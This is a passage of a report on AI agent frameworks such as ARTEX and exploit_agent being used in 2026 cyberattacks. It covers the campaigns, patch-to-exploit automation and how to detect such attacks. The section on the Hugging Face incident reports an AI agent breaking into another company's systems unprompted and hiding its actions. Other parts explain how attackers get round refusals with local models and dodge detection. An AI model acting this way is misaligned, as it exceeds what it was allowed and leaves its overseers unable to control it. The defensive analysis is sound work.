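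The counts also miss careful attackers, who would hide the console behind a firewall where internet scans can't find it. The FBI thinks the true number of installations is probably much higher for this reason. The exposed consoles may well belong disproportionately to beginners and people trying the program out, so they may not be typical. A console's language is weak evidence of who uses it, because it depends on which version someone installed, and the user may speak another language. About 80% of the consoles with a readable title were in Chinese.

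### The dispute over publishing such tools

ARTEX's developer says it is meant for authorised security testing, which is an ordinary purpose. Testers normally have to do a lot of manual work to coordinate separate programs. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes a similar open-source framework that automates much of this work.

There is also evidence that AI agents can be good at penetration testing. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* reports a contest between AI agents and ten human professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent framework called ARTEMIS, which is unrelated to ARTEX, found nine real vulnerabilities and did better than nine of the professionals. Other agents did less well. An organisation that can't afford regular professional tests could benefit a great deal from a free tool of ARTEMIS's quality.

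Another advantage of open code is that defenders can study it. Café Security Research could examine ARTEX's missing safeguards because the source code was available, and NebuSec could test its decoys on unmodified copies of the tool. If ARTEX had been secret, defenders would have had to learn much more of this from actual attacks.

The first argument against release is that the program works equally well for attackers and defenders. ARTEX can't verify that its user has permission, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. An attacker can also exploit a flaw immediately, while a company has to find out who is responsible for the system, prepare a fix and make sure that the fix doesn't break anything. Finally, the copies of ARTEX show that a developer who regrets publishing a tool can't withdraw it.

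Publishing ARTEX probably had an effect even though attackers already had alternatives. PentAGI and Cairn were online before June, and CISA found that these frameworks rely on existing techniques, so defenders of publication can fairly argue that attackers would have used something else. But by Intezer's count, ARTEX is by far the most widely used of these frameworks, despite being the newest. This suggests that an easier or better-known tool can attract people who would not have bothered with the alternatives, although some of those people are testers.

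The public evidence shows the harm from ARTEX more clearly than the benefit, partly because successful attacks tend to become public, while a company that finds and fixes its own flaw has little reason to announce it. Even so, the developer could have made ARTEX safer by having it ask for approval before risky commands and block any command outside the agreed scope. Attackers could have removed these limits from the open code, so the limits would mainly have helped honest testers avoid attacking a stranger by mistake. Keeping the code private from the start and checking customers before giving them access would have done more to keep ARTEX away from criminals, but it would also have prevented most of the outside research into how ARTEX works.

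## Documented attacks and how far AI ran them

The FBI named two campaigns in its November notice, one against South Korean financial companies and one against customers of ConnectWise. Attackers used ARTEX in both. Researchers know more about the South Korean attacks because the attacker left working files, including records of requests to AI models, on servers anyone could access.

### South Korean financial companies

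Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker stole personal data from South Korean banks and other financial companies. Park (2026) reported in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* that the attacks targeted less protected systems used by employees, outside contractors and loan agents, rather than the banks' central networks. Coker (2026) reported in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that one bank lost data through a service brokers use to check the progress of loans, and another through a system that supports employees' work on mobile phones. The attacker probably also tried usernames and passwords from earlier leaks, a technique called credential stuffing.

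CrowdStrike traced the attacks to one IP address, where it found a running copy of ARTEX and an open folder. A document in the folder led to a second server with ARTEX settings and saved sessions from Claude Code. The targets in these records overlapped with the companies that had reported breaches, so it is fairly certain that the campaign used ARTEX.

The agents did much of the technical work. According to Coker, the attacker mainly used ARTEX to find vulnerabilities and break into particular services. The attacker also wrote instructions in Chinese for how a model should carry out penetration tests, and handled the steps after the theft, such as asking Claude where criminals usually sell Korean data and how to find Telegram groups that trade in it.

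An experienced data thief would probably have known this already, so the questions give some support to the FBI's claim that ARTEX helps people with little expertise. But a skilled hacker could still be bad at selling stolen data. In another session, the user asked Claude to write a security researcher's CV, which suggests some technical background. CrowdStrike used the personal details in that request to identify a possible suspect in China's Guangdong province, but could not confirm the person's link to the attacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*).

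CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker wanted money. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) adds that the records contained no specific plan for making any. Both findings fit someone who stole the data first and looked for buyers afterwards. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike thought the case mattered because AI "allows one human to target many customers in a very short period", quoted in Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article.

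The FBI's figure of about 67,000 victims matches a count from 5 October, when only seven companies had reported leaks. Two of those companies, Shinhan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank, accounted for about 65,000 of the victims. South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) later published much higher totals, reported in Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, and in The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026).

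| Date of count (2026) | Companies | Data exposed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October | 7 | More than 67,000 people | Park |
| 14 October | 16 | About 100,000 records | Park |
| 5 November | 37 | More than 470,000 records | The Korea Times |

The FBI was therefore using an old figure on 13 November, but the newer ones aren't necessarily better measures of what ARTEX did. In mid-October the FSC was still investigating whether one group was behind all the attacks, and The Korea Times did not attribute the November total to ARTEX. Companies that search their systems after a scare will also find unrelated leaks. One customer can have several records, so the number of records can't be read as the number of people.

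Along with the November total, about 1 billion won ($745,000) was reported stolen from some smaller brokerages, insurers and online financial businesses. No customers' money was taken. CrowdStrike's findings, as Coker described them, cover only stolen data, so a different attacker may have taken the money.

The FSC's descriptions of the data also conflict. In October the FSC said the leaked information included names and resident registration numbers, South Korea's national identity numbers. In November it said the leaks contained no customer names or national identification numbers that could be used for illegal transactions. It may have meant that no one had lost the full combination of details a thief would need.

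### ConnectWise Cloud Backup

ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other businesses' IT. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' e-mail and files from Microsoft 365, so each customer has to give the backup application access to its tenant. The application logs in with its own credentials, separate from any employee's. Someone who steals them can log in as the application and use whatever permissions customers have given it. Reaching customers through their supplier in this way is called a supply-chain attack.

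ConnectWise reported unauthorised application identities on 17 October and suspended the service until 28 October, according to Kovar (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO*. Four days after the report, Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group active since 2021. Microsoft did so because IP addresses that ConnectWise had published matched addresses from Microsoft's investigations of the group, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*.

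Matching addresses are useful evidence, but different attackers can use the same rented server. The cloud security company Wiz also found an overlap with Storm-0940 when it investigated ARTEX attacks on other software vendors in October. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) describes how the agents first downloaded the code and documentation that websites provide to browsers and programmers, then looked for ways around the login and tried to reach customer data. Wiz found the same tools and methods as well as the same servers, which strengthens the attribution. But it used the group's known indicators to search for further attacks, so its work isn't fully independent of Microsoft's.

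Microsoft credited ARTEX with speeding up one part of the ConnectWise attack, the use of the backup application to log in to customers' tenants. Greig doesn't explain how Storm-0940 got the application's credentials. The rest of the attack depended on that theft, which people may have carried out without AI.

The most quoted number from the case, 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, is a poor measure of what AI contributed, because an ordinary script can send login requests that fast. Microsoft counted more than 111,000 failed logins on 11 October alone, five days before the breach came to light, and nearly 98% of the activity ended in a lockout. During a lockout, the login system temporarily stops accepting attempts for an account. Further guesses only alert the defenders, so a careful human intruder would probably have slowed down.

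### "Enabled access to" or "attempted sign-ins to"

The FBI's own file still had "enabled access to" on 16 November, three days before Hays Post published the version with "attempted sign-ins to".

The second version matches Microsoft's findings. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) reported on 23 October that Storm-0940 had tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. A day earlier, Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) had objected to a headline claim that an AI agent had "hacked" them all. The FBI seems to have made the same mistake three weeks later and then corrected it. The change probably does not reflect new evidence from November.

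The attackers probably got into some ConnectWise customers' Microsoft 365 tenants, but no public figure exists for how many. *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the shutdown followed "unauthorized access" to tenants, and that ConnectWise was investigating whether the attackers had full access to clients' systems through stolen tokens. *ConnectWise breach* (McCallion, 2026) quoted the company as having observed "no successful threat activity" on its own environments, which are separate from customers' tenants.

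The wording makes little practical difference to a business on the list of 2,250, because it has to check its records even if the attack failed. *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026) describes an IT provider in New York whose staff needed several hours to confirm that neither the company nor its customers had been affected.

The difference between trying to enter a tenant and entering it matters much more for judging what AI agents can do. An attempt takes almost no effort, so 2,250 of them show only that the attackers had a list of tenants and a program that could work through it. If the attackers had entered all 2,250, ARTEX would have helped them turn one supplier's stolen credentials into thousands of break-ins.

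### Where the three-hour figure comes from

Greig's article confirms that the FBI's figure of "under three hours" came from Microsoft. In the same research on Storm-0940, Microsoft found that in multiple instances the group went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. The figure doesn't describe the ConnectWise attack in particular, or any other single intrusion. The wider campaign began in September, and its victims included government bodies and companies in aerospace, defence, finance, manufacturing, technology and energy.

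Microsoft also wrote that "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful", which the FBI left out of its summary. EconoTimes reported hundreds of targets. The three-hour figure therefore describes some of the successes in a campaign that mostly failed. It also covers only the time to gain privileged access, so the attackers may have needed much longer to find and copy the data they wanted.

Whether three hours is remarkable depends on how the attackers got in. An intruder who starts with stolen credentials for a powerful cloud application may have privileged access as soon as the first login succeeds, with or without AI. An agent that finds an unknown flaw in a company's website and works up to administrator rights in three hours has done something much harder. Without a breakdown of the cases, readers can't tell which kind of attack the three-hour figure reflects.

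Microsoft returned to the subject on 25 November in *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026). Citing that report, Faisal (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI Attacks* that some intruders had gained privileged access within minutes. These may be newer cases, since Microsoft was by then writing about six groups instead of one.

### Vapor Panda

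The clearest example of people and agents working together is an espionage campaign that CrowdStrike attributes to Vapor Panda, a group with links to China. The group used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from their control server, which was intermittently open to the internet.

Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the server directed attacks at organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, beginning on 17 October. Vapor Panda broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably compromised a third, and got into an interior ministry in the Middle East. In one operation it targeted 19 American organisations, including companies in the semiconductor, defence and nuclear sectors. CrowdStrike is the only source for this account,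 which no government or victim had publicly confirmed when the article appeared in early November.

*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a person who ran a campaign by directing a hierarchy of agents. The agents shared what they had learned, tried another route when blocked, and avoided computers with security software that might detect them. They had a good deal of autonomy in working out how to follow the direction the person set.

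In one intrusion, the agents' planning alone took about 1.4 billion input tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. Much of this was probably the same text read repeatedly, because an agent program typically sends its earlier results back to the model at each step.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). That is less than 5% of the targets. The true share could be higher, since CrowdStrike can't see inside every network, but most of the targets may have seen only suspicious traffic. Nine intrusions can still do serious damage, since the victims include foreign ministries.

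### Other attacks, with and without ARTEX

Besides Storm-0940, Microsoft named Storm-3358, Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet as users of ARTEX. The last two have links to North Korea. Storm-3358, a financially motivated group, began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026) also lists campaigns against Indian financial institutions, the British domain registrar 123 Reg and the European Commission. Some of the listed campaigns may have failed, so the list is better evidence of how widely attackers have tried ARTEX than of how much harm they have done with it.

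Microsoft wrote that these groups use ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing: scanning networks, attacking credentials and exploiting websites. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda have both been active since 2021, long before ARTEX existed. The more important change may be among people like the South Korean attacker, who had no known record.

Some attacks involved AI tools other than ARTEX. The campaign that Unit 42 documented, in which an agent changed targets after an exploit failed, used DeepSeek inside Hermes Agent. The South Korean attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code, so that case can't be credited to ARTEX alone. Claims Journal also mentions an Australian government finding that an autonomous OpenAI agent breached a health statistics portal in June, before ARTEX was released.

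Another campaign targeted customers of the print-management company PaperCut in August, the month of the first known misuse of ARTEX. The timing alone doesn't connect the two, and the FBI's FLASH summary did not include PaperCut among the notable ARTEX campaigns. Counting the PaperCut attacks as ARTEX attacks would require evidence from the attackers' servers or the victims' records.

The "numerous" incidents that CISA said it had responded to in the United States are also hard to attribute to one tool, because CISA's alert covered five frameworks and the agency did not break down the incidents by framework.

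### How common the attacks are, and what AI changed

These cases are a poor sample of AI-assisted attacks. Researchers could reconstruct the South Korean and Vapor Panda campaigns in detail because the attackers left their servers open. More careful attackers would leave fewer traces, and a victim might never learn that an agent had done the work, which would make these attacks look rarer than they are. But ARTEX was famous by mid-October, so investigators were looking for it and companies had good reason to publish whatever they found, which would make the attacks look more typical than they are. No one has published a count of all serious intrusions over the same months that would show what share involved AI.

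The cases also can't show how many of the attacks would have succeeded without AI. Many of the victims had weaknesses that a person could have exploited. By 8 October the FSC had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial companies it had reviewed, including missing patches, weak login checks and no round-the-clock monitoring. In the ConnectWise case, the stolen credentials would have been useful to any intruder.

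AI may have increased the number of targets more than the chance of success against each one. If Vapor Panda had worked by hand and had time to attack only 20 of its 200 targets, the same success rate would have got it into about one organisation instead of nine. But it would probably have chosen those 20 carefully and spent longer on each, so it might have got into four or five, perhaps including the same foreign ministries. Microsoft could estimate AI's effect better by comparing Storm-0940's attacks before and after the group adopted ARTEX, if it has good enough records of the earlier ones.

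## What Google found: security patches turned into attacks

The attackers who used ARTEX often got in with leaked passwords or through mistakes in a company's own website. The operator of exploit_agent instead used the security patches that software makers publish to find weaknesses.

### Why a patch reveals the flaw it repairs

Suppose the file-sharing program on the medical wholesaler's portal let anyone download a document without logging in, because its programmers forgot to add a check. The maker adds the check in a new version. Someone who compares the two versions will find a few new lines that require a login, and can work out that the old version didn't require one.

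The maker can keep the details out of its announcement, but it can't hide the change, because customers need the new code to install it. The old and new versions of many web applications are particularly easy to compare because their makers distribute readable code. With most other programs, an attacker first has to reconstruct readable code from the finished product.

Attackers studied patches long before they had language models. Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, and security staff nicknamed the next day "Exploit Wednesday". But using a patch this way required someone who could read unfamiliar code, pick the security fix out of many unrelated changes and write an exploit for it. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, argued that AI lowers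 the cost of work that small criminal groups might previously have needed a specialist to do.

Patched flaws suit language models because so much information about them is public. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) lists the code changes, the maker's release notes and published research. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use models on n-days than to hunt for zero-days. A patch tells an attacker that there was a flaw and roughly where it was, whereas someone hunting for a zero-day may search an entire program and find nothing.

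An attacker can also install the old version on their own computer and test an exploit there as often as necessary. Heelan argued in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that when an agent has a suitable environment and tools and needs no human help, the main limit on its output is how much text the user can pay a model to process. Writing exploits for patched flaws comes close to meeting those conditions. Moving through a victim's network is harder to automate this way because a failed attempt can set off an alarm.

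### What exploit_agent does

exploit_agent monitors popular web applications for patches. When a patch appears, it compares the code from before and after, infers which flaw the maker fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes this as a continuous process that combines several agents and several language models.

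The operator had connected exploit_agent to frontier models and local ones. Frontier models are the most capable available, and users normally reach them through an AI company's servers with an API key, a type of access token. Local models run on hardware the user controls. They are usually weaker, but no AI company can see the requests or cut off access. An operator with both could use a local model for anything a frontier model refused to do, though it isn't clear that this operator did.

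An ARTEX user names a target and the agents look for any way in, whereas exploit_agent starts with a flaw and attacks systems that have it. The release of a patch sets off the next attack without a new instruction from the operator. A small organisation the operator has never heard of could become a target because it runs a popular program.

Because of its design, exploit_agent would not detect the backup password in the wholesaler's settings file or a flaw in a website the wholesaler had built for itself.

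### How quickly a patch can become an exploit

Google doesn't appear to have published how long exploit_agent took. Faisal writes that the period in which organisations can safely install a patch is "collapsing to hours". That may be right, but the best evidence comes from other cases.

In *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, the blogger valmarelox described an AI system that produced working exploits for published vulnerabilities (CVEs) in 10 to 15 minutes, for about $1 each. At that price, an attacker could attempt every new CVE for about $130 a day, based on the blogger's figure of about 130 new CVEs daily. Many attempts would fail or cost far more, because some vulnerabilities affect software whose code isn't public, or equipment that is hard to obtain for testing. Even so, an attacker with a small budget would no longer have to study only a few patches.

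In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software as zero-days. Riley reports that researchers and the security company Huntress then used language models to create working exploits within a day of disclosure. Criminals with the same models could presumably have worked about as fast as these defenders. Four days after disclosure, a mass campaign began against PaperCut's customers. Investigators believe it relied on AI-written exploits.

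| Case | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| valmarelox's system | 10–15 minutes | Producing an exploit for a published flaw |
| PaperCut, researchers and Huntress | Under a day | From disclosure to working exploits |
| PaperCut, mass campaign | Four days | From disclosure to attacks on customers |
| exploit_agent | No known figure | – |

These times measure different things. An organisation that installs patches within two days would have patched in time for the mass campaign against PaperCut, but might be too late for an automated attack that began within an hour. One that takes three weeks, as the wholesaler did, would be too late for both.

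AI-written exploits often fail. The makers of PHP, a programming language used for many websites, patched two vulnerabilities on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's complaint about "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't".

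These failures are weaker evidence about exploit_agent than they seem, because people who post an exploit online may never have tried it, while exploit_agent ran the ones it wrote. If an exploit fails, the operator loses little more than the cost of running the model and can let the agents try again. Even a low success rate could therefore produce many break-ins if the agents attack enough sites.

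### What the server contained

Google's researchers found exploit_agent on a staging server, a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen files. The operator had left the server exposed to the internet, the same mistake that let CrowdStrike reconstruct the South Korean and Vapor Panda campaigns. It held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for searching networks from the inside, guessing passwords and installing web shells. Another script deleted web shells that rival attackers had left.

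The stolen data is strong evidence that the operator had broken into real organisations and was not just experimenting. It is weaker evidence that exploit_agent was responsible, because the operator could also have got in with the password-guessing scripts. But Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google and one of the report's authors, told Information Age that the attacker had used language models to exploit vulnerabilities and gain unauthorised access to organisations. Google may have based this on unpublished records from the server.

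Matthews pointed out that Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked with exploit_agent. There may have been only a few. The keys for the language models were labelled "exploit_agent pilot" in a configuration file comment, which suggests that the operator was still testing the system.

The script that deletes rivals' web shells suggests the operator expected to find other intruders on the same sites. Sites like that are often badly maintained, and an attacker may not need AI to get into them. If most of the victims were sites like these, exploit_agent's successes would be weaker evidence of how it would do against a well-run organisation.

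The comments in the configuration file were in Russian, so whoever wrote them or was meant to read them probably knew the language. The comments don't establish a link to the Russian state, because Russian is widely spoken outside Russia, many Russian-speaking criminals have no connection to any government, and an attacker can leave comments in another language to mislead investigators. Google did not name a group or a state, and Information Age reported only that a Russian speaker may have developed or operated the framework.

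One of the comments is an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". This sounds like an AI coding assistant telling its user not to paste secret keys into the conversation. If so, the operator had AI help building exploit_agent and may not have been an expert programmer. But "the chat" could also be a chat between members of a group.

Records of the victims suggest that the operator was most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Such sites commonly run on the kind of popular web applications that exploit_agent monitors, so the operator may have targeted these sectors partly because exploit_agent could attack them. This explains the concentration in France less well, since the same applications are popular in many countries. The operator may have given exploit_agent a list of French sites or had a buyer for French data. A government might want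 access to French media, but so might a criminal who makes money by redirecting a site's visitors to scams.

### Cairn and the PentAGI-based tool

Google's report also covers attacks that used open-source frameworks. One threat actor used Cairn during an intrusion against the American aerospace sector. Another built a customised platform on PentAGI and used it between late August and early October to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities.

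Neither case is as automated as exploit_agent appears to be. Riley writes that attackers used such frameworks to automate separate steps of an intrusion, which implies people directed the rest. The scans in Asia are weak evidence of harm, because an attacker who finds a vulnerability may not be able to use it.

Some attackers are building their own tools instead of adapting public ones. Markovic reports that Google found evidence that a group linked to China was developing an automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

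### How much of the attack was automated

Some journalists described Google's finding in stronger terms than Google did. Otto wrote that AI had run the entire attack with no human involved. Vanderlee's claim covers only three steps: finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to gain access. In the medical wholesaler example, exploit_agent would have got the threat actor into the supplier portal, but the threat actor would still have needed to find the backup password, reach the customer database and copy the records.

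Scripts for some of the later work were on the same server, but their presence doesn't show whether an agent or a person started them.

| Part of the operation | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Building exploit_agent and connecting it to models | A person, possibly with AI help |
| Choosing which applications to monitor | Probably a person |
| Comparing the code and inferring the flaw | AI agents |
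| Writing the exploit and launching it | AI agents |
| Searching networks and installing web shells | Scripts, started by a person or an agent |
| Deciding what to do with the stolen data | Probably a person |

"Finding the vulnerability" here also means only that exploit_agent used the patch to work out a flaw that the maker had already found or that someone else had reported to the maker. Language models are much better at exploiting a vulnerability when they have a description of it than when they have to find it themselves.

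Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reported that the company's analysts placed the threat as a whole at Stage 5 on the scale they used. At that stage, AI models carry out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google wrote in the same announcement that attackers were scanning for updates and building exploits "all without human involvement". Both descriptions can be true if the operator sets the system up and then leaves it to run, but a reader who saw only the second could easily think that no person was responsible for the attacks.

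"Fully automated" therefore accurately describes the part of the attack from the release of a patch to the attempt to break in, which matters because it used to require rare skills. A person still had to decide to attack, just as a person sets the goal for ARTEX, and would probably profit from the result.

### Whether exploit_agent was the first

Vanderlee called exploit_agent "the first example that we identified". Google sees many attacks, partly through Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for clients, but it found exploit_agent because the operator left a server open. A more careful attacker could have built something similar earlier without anyone noticing.

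Riley notes that when Google published its previous report on the subject, on 8 September, it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. It had seen a similar attack, though. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an attacker who gave an AI coding chatbot a simple prompt and a set of instructions for agents. In less than six hours, the attacker used them to plan, build and carry out a campaign that stole credentials on a large scale. The main difference seems to be that this attacker collected credentials, while exploit_agent turned newly patched flaws into exploits.

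Google had also announced a different first in May. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* summarises the case, in which an attacker planned to make wide use of a zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped to develop. Google thinks it may have prevented the attack by discovering the exploit. The May case may have required more difficult technical work because it involved a zero-day, but exploit_agent was new because the agents also launched the exploits they wrote.

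Like most of the companies that published research on ARTEX, Google sells security products. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google's short announcement of the November findings, also promoted Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Google's Gemini models to find and fix flaws. The slogan that accompanied the findings, "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived", is a broad conclusion to draw from one server.

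### Anthropic's 2025 espionage case

A year before Google's report, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it also presented as a first. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve the move from scanning to exploitation or decide which data to take.

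exploit_agent's operator had removed the first of those approvals. On the other hand, the agents in Anthropic's case did much more after they got in, including searching for credentials and sorting stolen data. Which attack was "more automated" depends on whether one counts the decisions left to people or the amount of work done by AI. Google can fairly claim a first for an attack that needs no approval before exploitation, but Anthropic had already documented agents doing most of a longer intrusion.

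Anthropic later wrote that it had given the espionage campaign its maximum risk score of 100, and used the case to argue that the software attackers build around a model will become a better sign of danger than the techniques they request. That software connects the stages of an attack so that the model can continue on its own. exploit_agent fits this argument because comparing code and writing exploits are familiar tasks, and the operator's main contribution was to join them into a process that keeps running.

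### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mancini described this as the first case of OpenAI models escaping human instructions and hiding what they had done. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident and accused it of disregarding public safety. In response, OpenAI pointed to the technical report it had published on what its agents did.

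On this account, the incident involved less human direction than exploit_agent did, because no one had told the agent to attack Hugging Face. Otto adds that it did not appear to be aimed at specific targets. If "first autonomous attack" means the first time an AI agent broke into someone else's system without a person directing it, the Hugging Face incident came about four months before Google's discovery.

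Google's claim is about threat actors, so the Hugging Face incident doesn't contradict it. That incident is better evidence of what a leading company's agent can do without direction, and exploit_agent of what criminals have built. The risks also differ, because OpenAI can investigate its own agent, change how it works and publish what it learns, while the operator of exploit_agent wants the attacks to succeed and is still unidentified.

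### Known flaws, attacked faster

exploit_agent supports the view of Google's John Hultquist that most attackers still go after known, unfixed problems, only "with much greater speed and scale". Every flaw it exploits in the way Google described already has a patch. Some attackers do use flaws that have none, and Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August alone, but exploit_agent was not built to find them.

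Google considers it highly likely that attackers will keep using such frameworks, because they are easy to adopt, easy to update with new exploits and can be scaled up to attack very large numbers of targets. The third reason is probably the most important for small organisations that have escaped so far only because no attacker got to them. Once the system is running, attacking one more site takes the operator almost no extra effort.

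Costello thought well-resourced state groups still had an advantage in long, sophisticated operations against particular targets. A ministry that such a group targets for spying may therefore gain little from worrying about exploit_agent specifically. The owner of an ordinary website has more reason to worry because, as Costello put it, a patch "only protects you once you've installed it".

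## How automated attacks can be detected

Fast patching doesn't stop an intruder with a leaked password, so defenders also need to notice attacks that are under way. Most of the evidence is in logs, the records that servers, login systems and cloud services keep of their activity. For example, a log entry from the medical wholesaler's portal gives the time of a request, the IP address it came from, the page it was for and whether it succeeded.

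The FBI lists both fixed traces, such as a particular name or address, and patterns of behaviour, such as a sudden burst of requests. A computer can search old logs for a fixed trace in minutes. Suspicious behaviour is harder to recognise because someone first has to work out what is normal for the organisation. But attackers also find their behaviour harder to change than a name.

### Names and addresses

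The word "artex" sometimes appears in a user agent, the text a program sends with each web request to identify itself, as in the FBI's example "artex-auth-pentest". The word can also appear in file names, and several files may be numbered consecutively. Trent lists similar traces from the Vapor Panda campaign, where the shorter form "artx" appeared in commands, a folder name and the names of cloud roles (sets of permissions).

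| Trace | Where it appears | How an attacker can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| "artex" in a user agent | Logs of websites and login systems | Send an ordinary browser's user agent |
| "artex" in file names | Servers and office computers | Rename the files |
| "artx" in commands, folders and cloud roles | Security software's records and cloud logs | Change the names in the tool's code |
| One of the FBI's 102 IP addresses | Any log that records where a connection came from | Rent another server or send traffic through a proxy |

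A match for "artex-auth-pentest" is good evidence that someone used ARTEX, but the lack of a match is very weak evidence that no one did. The FBI warns that attackers may change their user agent after the first scans, so the name might appear only in the oldest log entries. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 versions of ARTEX that users had set up from 11 forks. The Hacker News reported that ReversingLabs found agents that switched user agents with each burst of password guesses and replaced blocked IP addresses within minutes. Defenders also can't find ARTEX by searching their own computers, because it runs on the attacker's server.

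Cloud companies reassign IP addresses, so the FBI's list is most useful for searching past records. The FBI describes the addresses as "historically observed infrastructure" to be checked against current traffic or other intelligence, but it gave no dates for individual addresses, which makes checking them harder. If the wholesaler finds a listed address in its October logs, next to a successful login to the supplier portal, it should investigate. An address that first appears in the logs in December could have been reassigned by then, for example to a hospital placing an order.

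User agents can also make an attack look harmless. The FBI found that they may contain copied domain names or friendly words such as "authorized" and "security-scan". The sender writes the user agent, so the word "authorized" is not evidence of permission, but a hurried analyst could mistake the request for part of a test that a colleague had ordered.

Some of these requests come from legitimate testers, who also use ARTEX. Testers use free scanning programs such as nmap and nuclei, and Cisco Talos says frameworks of this kind run them too. The best check is to ask whoever would have ordered a test whether they did, and to compare the traffic with the dates and addresses they agreed with the testers. If nobody ordered a test, the wholesaler should treat the traffic as hostile, whatever its label.

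### How agents behave

A burst of requests appears in a log as hundreds of entries within a minute or two, often for pages that ordinary visitors never open. The requests may go to several APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data. The FBI says ARTEX and other AI frameworks send requests this way.

Speed can distinguish an agent from a person typing. Trent, citing comments to the press about Vapor Panda, gives a rate of more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with a maximum of around 40 for someone working by hand. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports a lower rate of more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds. A simple script can run commands even faster, so speed alone doesn't show that an attacker used AI.

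An attacker can make a burst less obvious by adding pauses or spreading the requests over many addresses. Some scanning also leaves no trace in the victim's logs. Cisco Talos found that the frameworks use Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet and let users search the results. An agent can use them to learn what software the wholesaler runs without sending the wholesaler any requests.

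Quickly corrected mistakes are a better sign of an agent. If the wholesaler's login page rejects a request because a field is missing, an agent may send a corrected request five seconds later, faster than a person usually could.

Many web servers record only which page was requested and whether the request succeeded, so the two attempts would look almost identical in the log. The wholesaler's own programmers may cause false alarms, especially if they use AI agents, because they make and correct the same kinds of mistakes when they test the portal. An attacker can hide the pattern by waiting between attempts or by practising on a private copy of the software.

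Agents also tend to use new credentials as soon as they find them. In the wholesaler's case, an agent might read the backup account's password in the portal's settings file and log in with it seconds later. Because the password is correct, the login doesn't appear among the failures. It is still unusual, because the backup account normally logs in from the backup server at night, not from the portal at two in the afternoon. The attacker could wait until night but would find it harder to disguise which machine the login came from. To spot the unusual machine, the wholesaler needs a record of where each account usually logs in, which many small companies don't have.

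The FBI also lists accounts created within seconds of each other as a sign of ARTEX. A login system usually records when each account was created, so this is easy to search for. But a company's personnel software may also create 40 accounts in a minute on the day new employees start. An attacker can avoid this sign by spacing the accounts out or taking over existing ones.

Other signs, according to The Hacker News, are sign-in attempts exactly one second apart and applications that give themselves new credentials. Intruders can easily vary the timing, but would find it harder to do without the new credentials, which preserve their access.

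Attackers can generally change a name easily, but they have to slow down to hide their behaviour. An agent that waits an hour between steps is much harder to notice, but it gives defenders more time and attacks fewer targets in a day.

### Whether logs can show that AI was involved

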